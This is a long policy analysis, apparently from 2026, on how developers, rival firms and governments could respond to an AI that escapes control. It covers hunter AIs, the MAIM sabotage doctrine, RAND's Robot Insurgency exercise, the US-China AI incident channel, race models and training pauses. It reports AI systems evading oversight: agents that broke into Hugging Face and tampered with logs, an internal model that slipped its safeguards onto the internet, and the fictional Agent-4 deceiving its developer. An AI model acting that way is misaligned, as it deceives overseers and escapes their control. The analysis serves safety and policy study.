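A hunter AI could have much more compute than the escaped AI, because it could use whole data centres while the escaped AI had to gather processing power from scattered machines. But it might need to be as independent as the escaped AI to defeat such an adaptable opponent. The restrictions that keep it under human control could make it too weak, and Vermeer thinks it may be impossible for a hunter to be both controlled and effective.

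If people lost control of the hunter, they would face a second AI that was good at spreading and had more compute than the first. Vermeer calls AI tools highly speculative but still considers them more likely to work than an electromagnetic pulse or an internet shutdown. He suggests that defenders could use the hunter first and then restrict the internet to stop any remaining copies of the first AI from spreading. The order matters because a shutdown would also keep the hunter from reaching those copies.

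The investigation of the July incident shows how difficult it can be to supervise an AI that is examining other AIs. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of access to GPT-5.6 Sol to study roughly 1,300 agents' records, many of them millions of tokens long. They could not have finished in time without AI, but GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack. It made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and it often adopted the agents' viewpoint uncritically. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out.

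The agents had also tampered with about 7% of the records, in what appeared to be small tests. A model from another developer would have faced the same altered evidence but been less likely to share the agents' faults. Comparing the findings of several unrelated models would be safer still, although people would have to resolve any disagreements.

### Why a rival might not help

A company whose best internal AI is capable and well-behaved might still decide not to lend it out, because doing so would show others how good it was. To help effectively, the company would also need to know a lot about the escaped model, and that model's developer would be reluctant to share this with a competitor. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues over a thousand unredacted records, but withheld some details of how it had trained the research model, and they could not run the model. A competitor would probably get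 less than these researchers, who came from two nonprofits.

Legal risk could also discourage other developers from helping. Sending an AI into other people's computers to delete a dangerous model would normally count legally as hacking, unless the owners had agreed. If the AI deleted the wrong files or disabled a hospital's systems, the company that sent it might have to pay for the damage. Doing nothing would usually be safer for the company. Analysing logs or repairing software at the owner's request avoids most of this risk, but it doesn't remove copies of the model from machines whose owners can't be found.

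A rival also gains commercially when the leader has to stop, because the rival can catch up by carrying on as usual. It can't train its next model on any chips it lends to the defence. These reasons not to help weaken as the danger grows, because the escaped AI might attack the rival's own data centres, and a government might respond by restricting every developer. Rivals therefore have the strongest reason to help once the danger is obvious, but by then the AI may have copied itself to many more machines.

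## What rival governments could do

A government that fears an AI project in another country can't order the developer to stop, but it can spy on the project, threaten or sabotage it, or ask the other government to step in. Most published plans assume that the AI obeys its owners and might make their country dominant, so they fit less well when nobody controls the AI.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

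The best-known plan is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect that any major power would sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival could turn its lead into lasting dominance, and that the threat of sabotage would discourage states from seeking such dominance.

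The name "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which a state that started a nuclear war could expect to be destroyed in return. But nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM states threaten to stop an AI project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

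The main activity that *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes to deter is "intelligence recursion", in which AI carries out AI research entirely by itself rather than assisting people as it does today. A state that attempted this might come to dominate the others, or it might lose control of the resulting AI.

Sabotage would start with quiet measures and become more forceful if those failed. The table sets out what each step would require.

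| Step | What the attacker needs to know | Time needed | Risk of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spying | Which developers and sites matter | Months or years, so it has to start early | Low, since states expect it |
| Covert degradation, such as insiders or hackers spoiling a training run | How the developer trains its models, and a way into its systems | Slow, and the effect may appear only when training ends | Low until the victim discovers it |
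| Open cyberattack, for example on cooling or power | Where the data centre is and how its equipment works | Fast once the attacker has access, but repairs may also be fast | Higher, especially if civilians lose electricity |
| Physical attack on data centres | Where the data centres are | Hours | Very high, since this is an armed attack on another country |

The later steps need less knowledge of the research but carry a greater risk of war. A state only needs to know a data centre's location to bomb it, and the largest ones are easy to find. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that these are too big and give off too much heat to put underground easily. But to justify an attack, the state would also need to know whether the AI inside is designing its successor, which it can't learn from the location.

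A developer whose data centre was destroyed would still have its methods and probably copies of its weights, and could continue on other machines. An attacker would therefore have to hit several sites or accept a short delay. Hendrycks and Khoja think a powerful state could cause a longer delay, perhaps of months or years, by blocking the supply of advanced chips.

### Whether the threat would work

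Critics have questioned whether the threat of sabotage would deter a determined state. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and his colleagues, who argue that a state would lose its project whether it stopped voluntarily or was successfully attacked, so it might as well continue and hope the attack fails.

This objection can be put as a simple inequality. Let V be the value of success to the state, p the chance that sabotage stops the project, and C any further cost of making the attempt. The attempt is worthwhile if

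(1 − p)·V > C

If C is zero, even a 99% chance of sabotage gives the state no reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja, in effect, reply that C is large. The state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would leave less for research, and it would face increasingly severe measures from its rivals. If V is 100 and p is 90%, the threat deters the state only if C is more than 10. A risk of war could easily push C above 10, but then the state would be holding back mainly for fear of war.

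Hendrycks and Khoja add that the threat of sabotage could be useful even against a state that kept developing advanced AI. If rivals threatened the most severe sabotage only against intelligence recursion, the state would have a reason to choose less dangerous methods.

Policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either the United States or China could get far enough ahead to dominate, because the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that recursion, in which AI helps develop better AI, could turn a small lead into a very large one. Whether they are right depends on how much advances in AI speed up further AI research, but a government that believed them might attack even if they were wrong.

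#### Seeing the danger in time

David Abecassis, who also worked on Barnett and colleagues' study of shutdown, argues that recursion could take only days or weeks, leaving rivals too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. If it were too fast, they say, states could agree on an earlier limit and verify compliance through inspections.

Even a few months might not be enough for a rival government to detect a speed-up and act. METR's staff needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal data, to estimate how much the company's progress had sped up. In Forethought's example with r at 3, software quality doubles five times in about ten and a half weeks, a 32-fold improvement. A foreign intelligence agency could act on a less precise estimate, but it would have much less access than METR did.

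Critics also say that MAIM lacks clear red lines, meaning thresholds that everyone knows would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja name recursion as one, and argue that deterrence can work without exact limits. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, but rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold.

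That comparison works better for a deliberate attack than for research that gradually becomes automatic. A state knows when it is attacking a power grid. But people still help with most code changes at Google DeepMind, and their role could shrink for years with no obvious point at which research became fully autonomous. A developer might reach that point before its own government noticed.

#### Attacking by mistake

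Rehman and colleagues also warn that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early. Jason Ross Arnold, another critic, worries that sudden advances could surprise governments. Hendrycks and Khoja accept both dangers but blame the race itself, which they think would lead to sabotage with or without MAIM. They want states to discuss their limits in advance and allow inspections, so that governments have to guess less.

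Inspections would help if states accepted them. Without inspections, a government that had prepared its attacks in advance could act on a mistake more quickly. The CIA's misjudgement of the Soviet bomb shows how large such mistakes can be. People may also take greater risks when they think they have little time. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise about a race with China. Participants who thought the first country to build human-level AI would gain an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

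MAIM also conflicts with containment over security. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect their AI projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. But the strict limits on network access and close guarding of the weights that make it harder for an AI to escape also make it harder for foreign agencies to see or sabotage the project. If a developer introduced these measures because it no longer trusted its own AI, a rival government might think the developer was preparing a bid for dominance.

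### Using sabotage against an AI that no state controls

MAIM's threat of sabotage could help prevent loss of control by discouraging states from leaving AI research to AI, which is one of the most likely routes to a misaligned superintelligence. An attacking state also wouldn't need to know whether the AI obeyed its developer, since the same sabotage would stop the project either way.

Deterrence is much less useful once an AI has escaped. The country it came from presumably wants to stop it too, so threatening that country achieves little. The threat might also do harm, because a government that expected an attack on its data centres would have a reason to keep quiet about an escape. If the AI expected an attack, it would have a reason to copy itself elsewhere first.

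Some methods of sabotage could still be useful. If the AI was running in a few known data centres, a foreign state that had already gained access to their cooling or power systems might be able to shut the centres down without waiting for an American court order. But covertly spoiling a training run would not affect an AI that had finished training, and spying on the developer might not reveal where copies of the AI were.

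Hendrycks and colleagues describe an uncontrolled AI with copies in scattered data centres. Some of these could be in neutral countries or in the country considering an attack on them. Bombing them would be far more dangerous than asking their operators to switch them off, and most operators would probably cooperate if they believed the warning. Governments would therefore need to convince one another quickly that the AI was acting alone.

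### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND's exercises on a global cyberattack tested what officials might do before they knew this. Smith and colleagues ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months starting in spring 2025, and RAND published the results on October 22. In each two-hour session, participants played members of the committee of senior officials that advises the US president on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

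The four sessions had 50 places. Current or former senior decision-makers filled 7 of them, other current or former government staff filled 10, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled 33. All 11 participants in the fourth session had worked in government, compared with 1 of the 12 in the third.

At the start, participants learned that a huge cyberattack had struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. The second half was set a week later, when officials learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories. They didn't communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

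#### Why participants first asked who was responsible

In all four sessions, participants tried to work out who had launched the attack, because the best response to one attacker could be the worst for another. They considered an attack by China an act of war, after which the United States would have to prepare for further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, participants wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading.

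The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. Suppose US officials were 60% sure that China, rather than an AI, was responsible for an attack. If they mobilised, there would be a 40% chance that they were confronting a country whose help they needed. An AI trying to delay the response would therefore benefit from making its attack look like another state's.

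Participants found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible for the attack. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. But participants in every session questioned whether the United States could shut down such machines on a wide scale. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or what to unplug first. The government would also need help from the companies, some of them foreign, that make and operate the machines.

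Uncertainty about further attacks made participants more willing to use aggressive and disruptive measures. Once they had confirmation that AI was responsible, every group wanted to strike back at it but didn't know how. Their suggestions ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many thought an effective response might be almost impossible by then, because the AI had spread so far.

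All four groups wanted a private channel to China, set up before any crisis. They also worried that other states might exploit the confusion, and asked for ways to deter them. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised ordinary telephone and internet services, so officials would need a separate, secure way to communicate.

#### What the exercise implies for response time

RAND chose the one-week gap between the two halves, so it isn't evidence of how long an investigation would take. But a similar delay occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI identified its own models as the source nine days after they had entered Hugging Face's systems. Both companies were American and had no reason to suspect each other of starting a war. Finding the source could take much longer if the victim were in China and the developer in the United States.

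A week is a long time for an AI to act unopposed. At the pace of the July intrusion, it could carry out about 27,000 actions in that time. If it started with 1,000 copies of itself and the number grew by half each day, it would have about 17,000 after a week.

The first response therefore has to rely mainly on measures that work without knowing who the attacker is, while investigators look for the source. This would save time only if officials already had a list of systems to isolate and the power to isolate them. In the exercise they had no such list, and American law gives them no quick way to cut off a data centre's electricity.

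The exercise is better evidence of what officials would ask for than of what would work. The sessions were short, no one played the Chinese government, and participants didn't have to carry out their plans. Still, the wish for quick attribution came up in every session, including those with few government officials.

### Preparing to withstand a crisis

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose an alternative to both racing and sabotage. They think an all-out race is dangerous for the United States because it rests on the belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at intellectual work, will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Under their "rideout" strategy, the United States would try to make sure it could survive the transition, whichever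 country built AGI first.

Under this strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new weapons that a rival might build with AI. A rival would then have less to gain from attacking, and the United States would have less reason to strike first out of fear. The strategy isn't meant to slow AI progress. It draws on the Cold War, when several strategic developments made the nuclear rivalry more stable. For instance, a country whose nuclear weapons can survive a surprise attack has less need to fire them at the first warning.

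Michael Mazarr, also of RAND, makes a related proposal in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He wants states to rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Restraint and assurance require some cooperation from the rival, but a country can become more resilient on its own.

Resilience has an advantage over MAIM in the first hours of a crisis, because it doesn't depend on knowing who the attacker is. Backup systems for water, food and payments help whether the attack comes from China or from an AI that nobody controls. The participants in the Robot Insurgency exercise asked for such backups.

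However, a more resilient AI industry could make shutdown harder. Data centres with their own power supplies and spare capacity in several places would survive an enemy attack better, but so would an AI running on them. The owners would need a way to switch off the data centres that the AI couldn't block. Resilience also doesn't stop a dangerous project, so it would be a poor substitute for prevention if an escaped AI could eventually overcome any defence.

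### The US-China incident channel

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, the private channel that RAND's participants wanted. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical, except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence". President Trump prefers that name for all AI, so the channel isn't limited to systems more capable than people. *Urgent* (2026), a short report from China's state news agency, Xinhua, also describes the dialogue and the channel separately.

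In the first hours of a crisis, one government could use the channel to tell the other that an attack came from an AI it didn't control. The victim could also use it to ask whether the other side recognised the attacker. Either message might prevent a military response to an accident.

The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wants the US and China each to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. But the governments haven't explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what they would tell each other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Public statements also don't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

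A government also can't warn anyone about an incident it hasn't discovered. If OpenAI's models had broken into a Chinese company in July, Washington could not have given a reliable warning until OpenAI worked out that its models were responsible. An inquiry from Beijing might have started the search for the source sooner. The channel is fast only if each government can get quick answers from its own companies.

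A government's warning that an AI had escaped would help only if the rival government believed it, and a state that had launched a deliberate attack could make the same claim. To be convincing, a warning might have to include evidence such as logs or details of the model, which the developer would want to keep secret. The governments could agree in advance on what evidence to share, so they wouldn't have to negotiate this during an attack.

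It may also matter which officials governments send to talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two countries held the dialogue in September as part of their trade consultations. Trade officials may not be able to interpret a cyberattack or reach military commanders quickly. Talks in Geneva in 2024 had a similar problem. The United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, which the research institution Brookings calls a mismatch.

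Such channels can also disappear. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the Geneva channel didn't survive the change of American administration. In 2024, after the Geneva talks, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. That principle might reduce the danger of an automatic nuclear response, but it doesn't help either side find out who is behind a cyberattack.

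The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). China's one-page statement gave few details. If the memorandum leads to a working military line, that line could be more useful than the AI channel in the first hours of an incident, because the most urgent task may be to stop commanders from treating an AI's actions as the start of a war.

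### The Shenzhen talks

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they still agreed on "minimum guardrails". Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China.

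Bessent later said the leaders had also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

If both countries kept a promise to require a person's approval for any attack, an unapproved attack would have to be an accident or a loss of control. However, a government under attack couldn't check in the first hours whether anyone had approved it, and the promise doesn't cover a commercial model that has escaped from a company. The promise would help most by slowing the response, since a person would have to approve any retaliation.

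### Wider agreements and national plans

On November 9, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reports that the signers included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

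The French government could therefore expect a warning if one of Anthropic's models escaped, but the warning might not come within hours. France has no such promise for a model from Google or a Chinese developer. The Call also gives France no power to shut down a data centre in another country. Since the signers include two of the leading developers, even a voluntary alert could reach some governments before a public announcement.

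On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for something much broader, a global framework for managing AI risks backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Governments could not use this proposal in an emergency now. Even if they met his one-year deadline, the framework would not exist until late 2027, and Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive that year.

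National plans can take effect sooner because they don't need another country's consent. China added AI safety to its national emergency response plan in 2025, alongside threats such as epidemics and cyberattacks. The change could help Chinese officials treat an escaped AI as an emergency from the start and decide more quickly which agencies should respond. But the plan doesn't require them to tell other governments, which would still depend on the incident channel for an official warning.

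## How competition changes the time available to respond

A government can act on an escaped AI only after someone notices the problem, and the people best placed to notice usually work for the developer. The time they spend checking a new model depends partly on how close the nearest rival is.

### A model of developers in a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model this pressure mathematically as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

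Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Bessent said in September 2026 that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters", which is close to an enmity of 1.

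Suppose that everyone's ability is public and the leader is ahead of its nearest rival by Δ. To win, the rival has to choose a safety level just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's level. Three lines give the result:

- If the rival accepts defeat, it can expect s(1 − e).
- If it cuts its precautions enough to win, it can expect almost s − Δ.
- It therefore accepts defeat if s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

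The leader chooses the highest safety level it can without losing, which is s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is above 1. With an advantage of Δ = 0.2 and e = 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If e rises to 1, it chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The leader takes more risk when e is higher because the rival is more willing to gamble to stop it.

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, because the best two are likely to be closer in ability. If abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2, the average gap between the best two is about 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to this range, with an enmity of 1.

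| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

More information about teams' abilities also raises the risk. A leader that knows a rival is just behind drops most of its precautions, while a team that knows nothing about abilities has less reason to drop its own because it can't tell whether the race is close. There are exceptions. When enmity between teams is low and ability matters little, publishing everyone's ability can be safer than letting each team know only its own. When teams know only their own ability and ability matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the risk.

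Public benchmark scores give today's developers roughly this kind of information about each other. The harmful information in the model is about ability, so the result doesn't mean that developers should keep their safety work secret. The model doesn't include outside inspectors who could tell a team that its rival is being careful.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge assuming that knowledge is exact, that enmity is equal, and that teams settle on their final choices immediately instead of reacting to each other over time. The model also leaves out what happens after a team finishes, so nobody can notice a fault and shut the AI down, and no follower can help. In the model, safety is only a disadvantage, although in practice a careful company might attract staff and customers.

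### Spending a lead

Real developers can use a lead to make their AI safer after they have built it. A developer with a six-month lead can pause for at most six months before the follower catches up. It could instead work at half speed for twelve months, losing half a month of its lead each month and giving up the same six months of progress in total.

The leader loses its lead sooner if its work leaks. If leaked methods let the follower work one and a half times as fast, the follower does six months of work in four months, so a leader with a six-month lead can pause for only four. Theft of the weights would end the lead at once, so a leader planning a long pause needs good security before the pause begins.

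Even a fully secure lead may be much too short. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it for alignment. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project argues that making the risk very small would take many years. All measured leads between the top developers are far shorter than either period, so no developer could gain that much time by pausing alone.

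If several developers paused together, their lead over the best project outside the group would limit how long they had to respond. For example, if every leading American developer of closed models had paused in early December, their lead over the best open-weight model would have been about three months, by Raschka's measure.

The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, has defended a plan of this kind. As Vitalik Buterin (2026) summarises it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, the companies most concerned about alignment race to widen their lead over the others, then pause together just before AI becomes extremely dangerous. During the pause, they work on making one AI as safe as possible, and they release it at the last moment before the other companies catch up.

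Buterin objects that the plan for careful companies to speed up now and gain time for safety work later is in practice the same as the nationalist case for racing, since both sides think they are the good ones and speed up for that reason. The plan also brings the dangerous period closer for everyone, because the careful companies have to move faster now to gain three more months for safety work at the end. It gains time only if the others don't speed up in response.

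In a reply that Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander says he would prefer a mutual pause that includes governments. His second choice is a pause among the most safety-minded companies, and he accepts that they might fail to agree on one.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests that one company could pause first. It would stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if its rivals didn't follow. If a company with a three-month lead paused for one month and nobody joined, it would still have a two-month lead. Irving admits that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were following, and companies rarely act on such evidence.

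### The two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that the AI Futures Project based on forecasts, shows how two different decisions about the same lead could turn out. In the scenario, OpenBrain's researchers find inconclusive evidence in the autumn of 2027 that their newest model, Agent-4, is misaligned. A Chinese project is about two months behind.

In the race ending, a committee of company and government officials decides to keep using Agent-4. The company makes superficial fixes, and the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 then designs a successor that serves Agent-4's own goals. The successor wins the government's trust, and a few years later the AIs kill almost everyone.

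In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts Agent-4 and brings in outside researchers, who confirm that it has been deceiving OpenBrain. The company shuts it down, goes back to an older model, and then builds new models whose reasoning people can read. To make up for the lost time, the US government has other American developers hand over most of their compute to OpenBrain. Humanity survives, but a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

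The slowdown succeeds because the scenario assumes that OpenBrain can solve alignment within months and that the government will remove its American competitors. Lifland, who helped write the scenario, now thinks a very safe transition would take many years. The endings are therefore more useful for illustrating the decision than as evidence that a two-month lead would be enough. The most realistic detail may be that the evidence is inconclusive, so the committee must decide whether to give up a known lead to deal with a fault that may not exist.

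### What developers did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace.

The race model gives this argument some support, but only under certain conditions. With two teams, Δ = 0.2 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 80% if both compete normally. If the leader instead commits to complete safety, the rival can win with a safety level just under 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to about 20%. But if there is a third team 0.1 behind the rival, the leader's commitment effectively leaves those two racing each other. The winner's safety level then falls to 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90%.

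Anthropic's reasoning is therefore stronger when several other developers are close together, as they were in 2026. But the model does not allow for the possibility that a pause could persuade others to stop, as Irving hopes.

On November 18, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The statement's organisers also cite the February decision. The Next Web reports that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, so they presumably don't all agree that Anthropic should have kept its promise to pause.

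OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), described the same pressure in *An Alien Mind*, an essay on keeping increasingly capable AI aligned. He published it on September 6, three days after the company released GPT-6 Astra. Axios quotes his view that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". According to *An Alien Mind: Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, a summary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), Pachocki says that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but that the problem also needs international coordination.

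Both companies have since delayed training. In September, OpenAI postponed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Anthropic delayed the main stage of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January.

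Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its safeguards against misuse. The company is moving more than 100 additional staff into alignment, security and safeguards, and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

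Delaying a training run by six weeks may delay dangerous capabilities by much less. Lifland reports a median estimate of two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's researchers can keep developing better methods while the run is on hold and use them when it starts. The delay still gives the company time to protect the next model's weights before they exist.

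Some employees think such measures are far from enough. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he thought it and OpenAI were racing towards systems that people might not be able to control. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills in November that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Like the February change, that statement leaves Anthropic free to decide when to slow down or hold back.

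### A waiting period before a model helps to build the next

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a law that would slow every frontier developer in the United States. Under one of its rules, a developer that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could extend the wait considerably.

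The aim is to prevent fully autonomous AI research, which Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement. Developers already use AI for many smaller research tasks, so a complete ban would be hard to define. A waiting period depends on the model's age, so no one has to decide which tasks are harmless.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and may lengthen it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the gap between this and the recommended 60 to 90 days as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström calculates that if six more generations of models lead to an AI that nobody can stop, six 14-day waits would gain only 84 days. By the same arithmetic, waits of 60 to 90 days would gain 12 to 18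 months.

Häggström assumes, in Anthropic's favour, that no progress happens during the waits, but researchers would continue working with older models. The AI Futures Project tried to allow for this in its model of AI progress, and Lifland reports the following median delays.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
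| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These estimates are very uncertain. The figures for the longer period assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous. The delay would be shorter if a developer could release a series of small updates without counting any of them as significantly more capable.

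A waiting period also gives people time to find a fault before the model can pass it on to its successor. OpenAI took eleven and a half days to notice that its models had reached the internet in July, so a 14-day wait would have been just long enough. Neither 14 nor 90 days would have been enough for the incident that Anthropic discovered after seven months. The time is useful only if the developer is actively looking for problems. The rule doesn't stop the model from doing other work, so a misaligned model could still try to escape during the wait.

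A company that waits alone risks falling behind its rivals, since a public lead can be as short as a week. If they all had to wait equally long, none would fall behind.

A small extension of the race model shows why a leader might want such a law. With Δ = 0.2 and e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2. If a law forbids any level below 0.5, the leader can raise its own to 0.7 and still tie with a rival at the legal minimum. The law therefore improves the leader's safety by more than it directly requires. This works only if the government can detect violations and the law covers the nearest rival.

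Because an American law wouldn't cover Chinese developers, Lifland recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible to gain time for an agreement with China. Under his proposal, if China refused, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

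### Releasing the model while it waits

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) supports the waiting period but wants to add the condition that a developer could use a model to build its successor only after the model had been publicly available for at least 90 days. The developer could take as long as it needed to add safeguards before release, and the public version could refuse to help with advanced AI research.

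Without such a rule, Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to grow. Preparing a model for release slows research because it takes work on safeguards, products and legal questions. Income from current models also matters less to a company that expects to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first. A release that threatened many jobs might also provoke the public and the government, while internal research would attract less attention.

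Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI think their best internal models are too dangerous to release. Patel replies that such a model is also too dangerous to use for building its successor. If a developer's monitors can't catch the model helping someone make a biological weapon, he argues, they can't be trusted to catch it corrupting the training of the next model.

This reply is convincing for a model that might pursue its own goals, but weaker for one that people might misuse. Some models might follow instructions reliably and be dangerous only because a criminal could get around their safeguards. The developer's own researchers have no reason to ask such a model for a weapon, so using it internally could be much safer than releasing it. Patel's rule would still require the developer to solve the problem of misuse before using the model for research. That would slow research further, which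 Patel would probably welcome.

Public release would help followers too. They could distil the new model for 90 days before the leader could use it to build the next one. If the public version refused to help with AI research, followers would gain less, but they could still copy its other abilities. The rule would shorten the leader's lead and leave less time for a later pause, but outsiders would know roughly how capable the leader's AI was and could look for faults that its developer had missed.

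### What competition adds to safety

Competition can also help containment. When rival developers are close in capability, an escaped AI is less likely to be far more capable than the AIs available to stop it, which helps if those AIs are trustworthy.

Rivals and customers can also notice problems that a single developer might miss or hide. In 2026, Amazon's researchers found the way around Fable 5's safeguards. OpenAI's incident that year led Anthropic to search its own records and find several more incidents. If one developer had a monopoly and kept its models secret, few outsiders could test them, and nobody could compare them with a competitor's.

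Amodei argues that competition can raise safety standards, which he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says that after a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in those practices. He acknowledges that commercial pressure also pushes standards down, and that a leading company speeds up the whole field.

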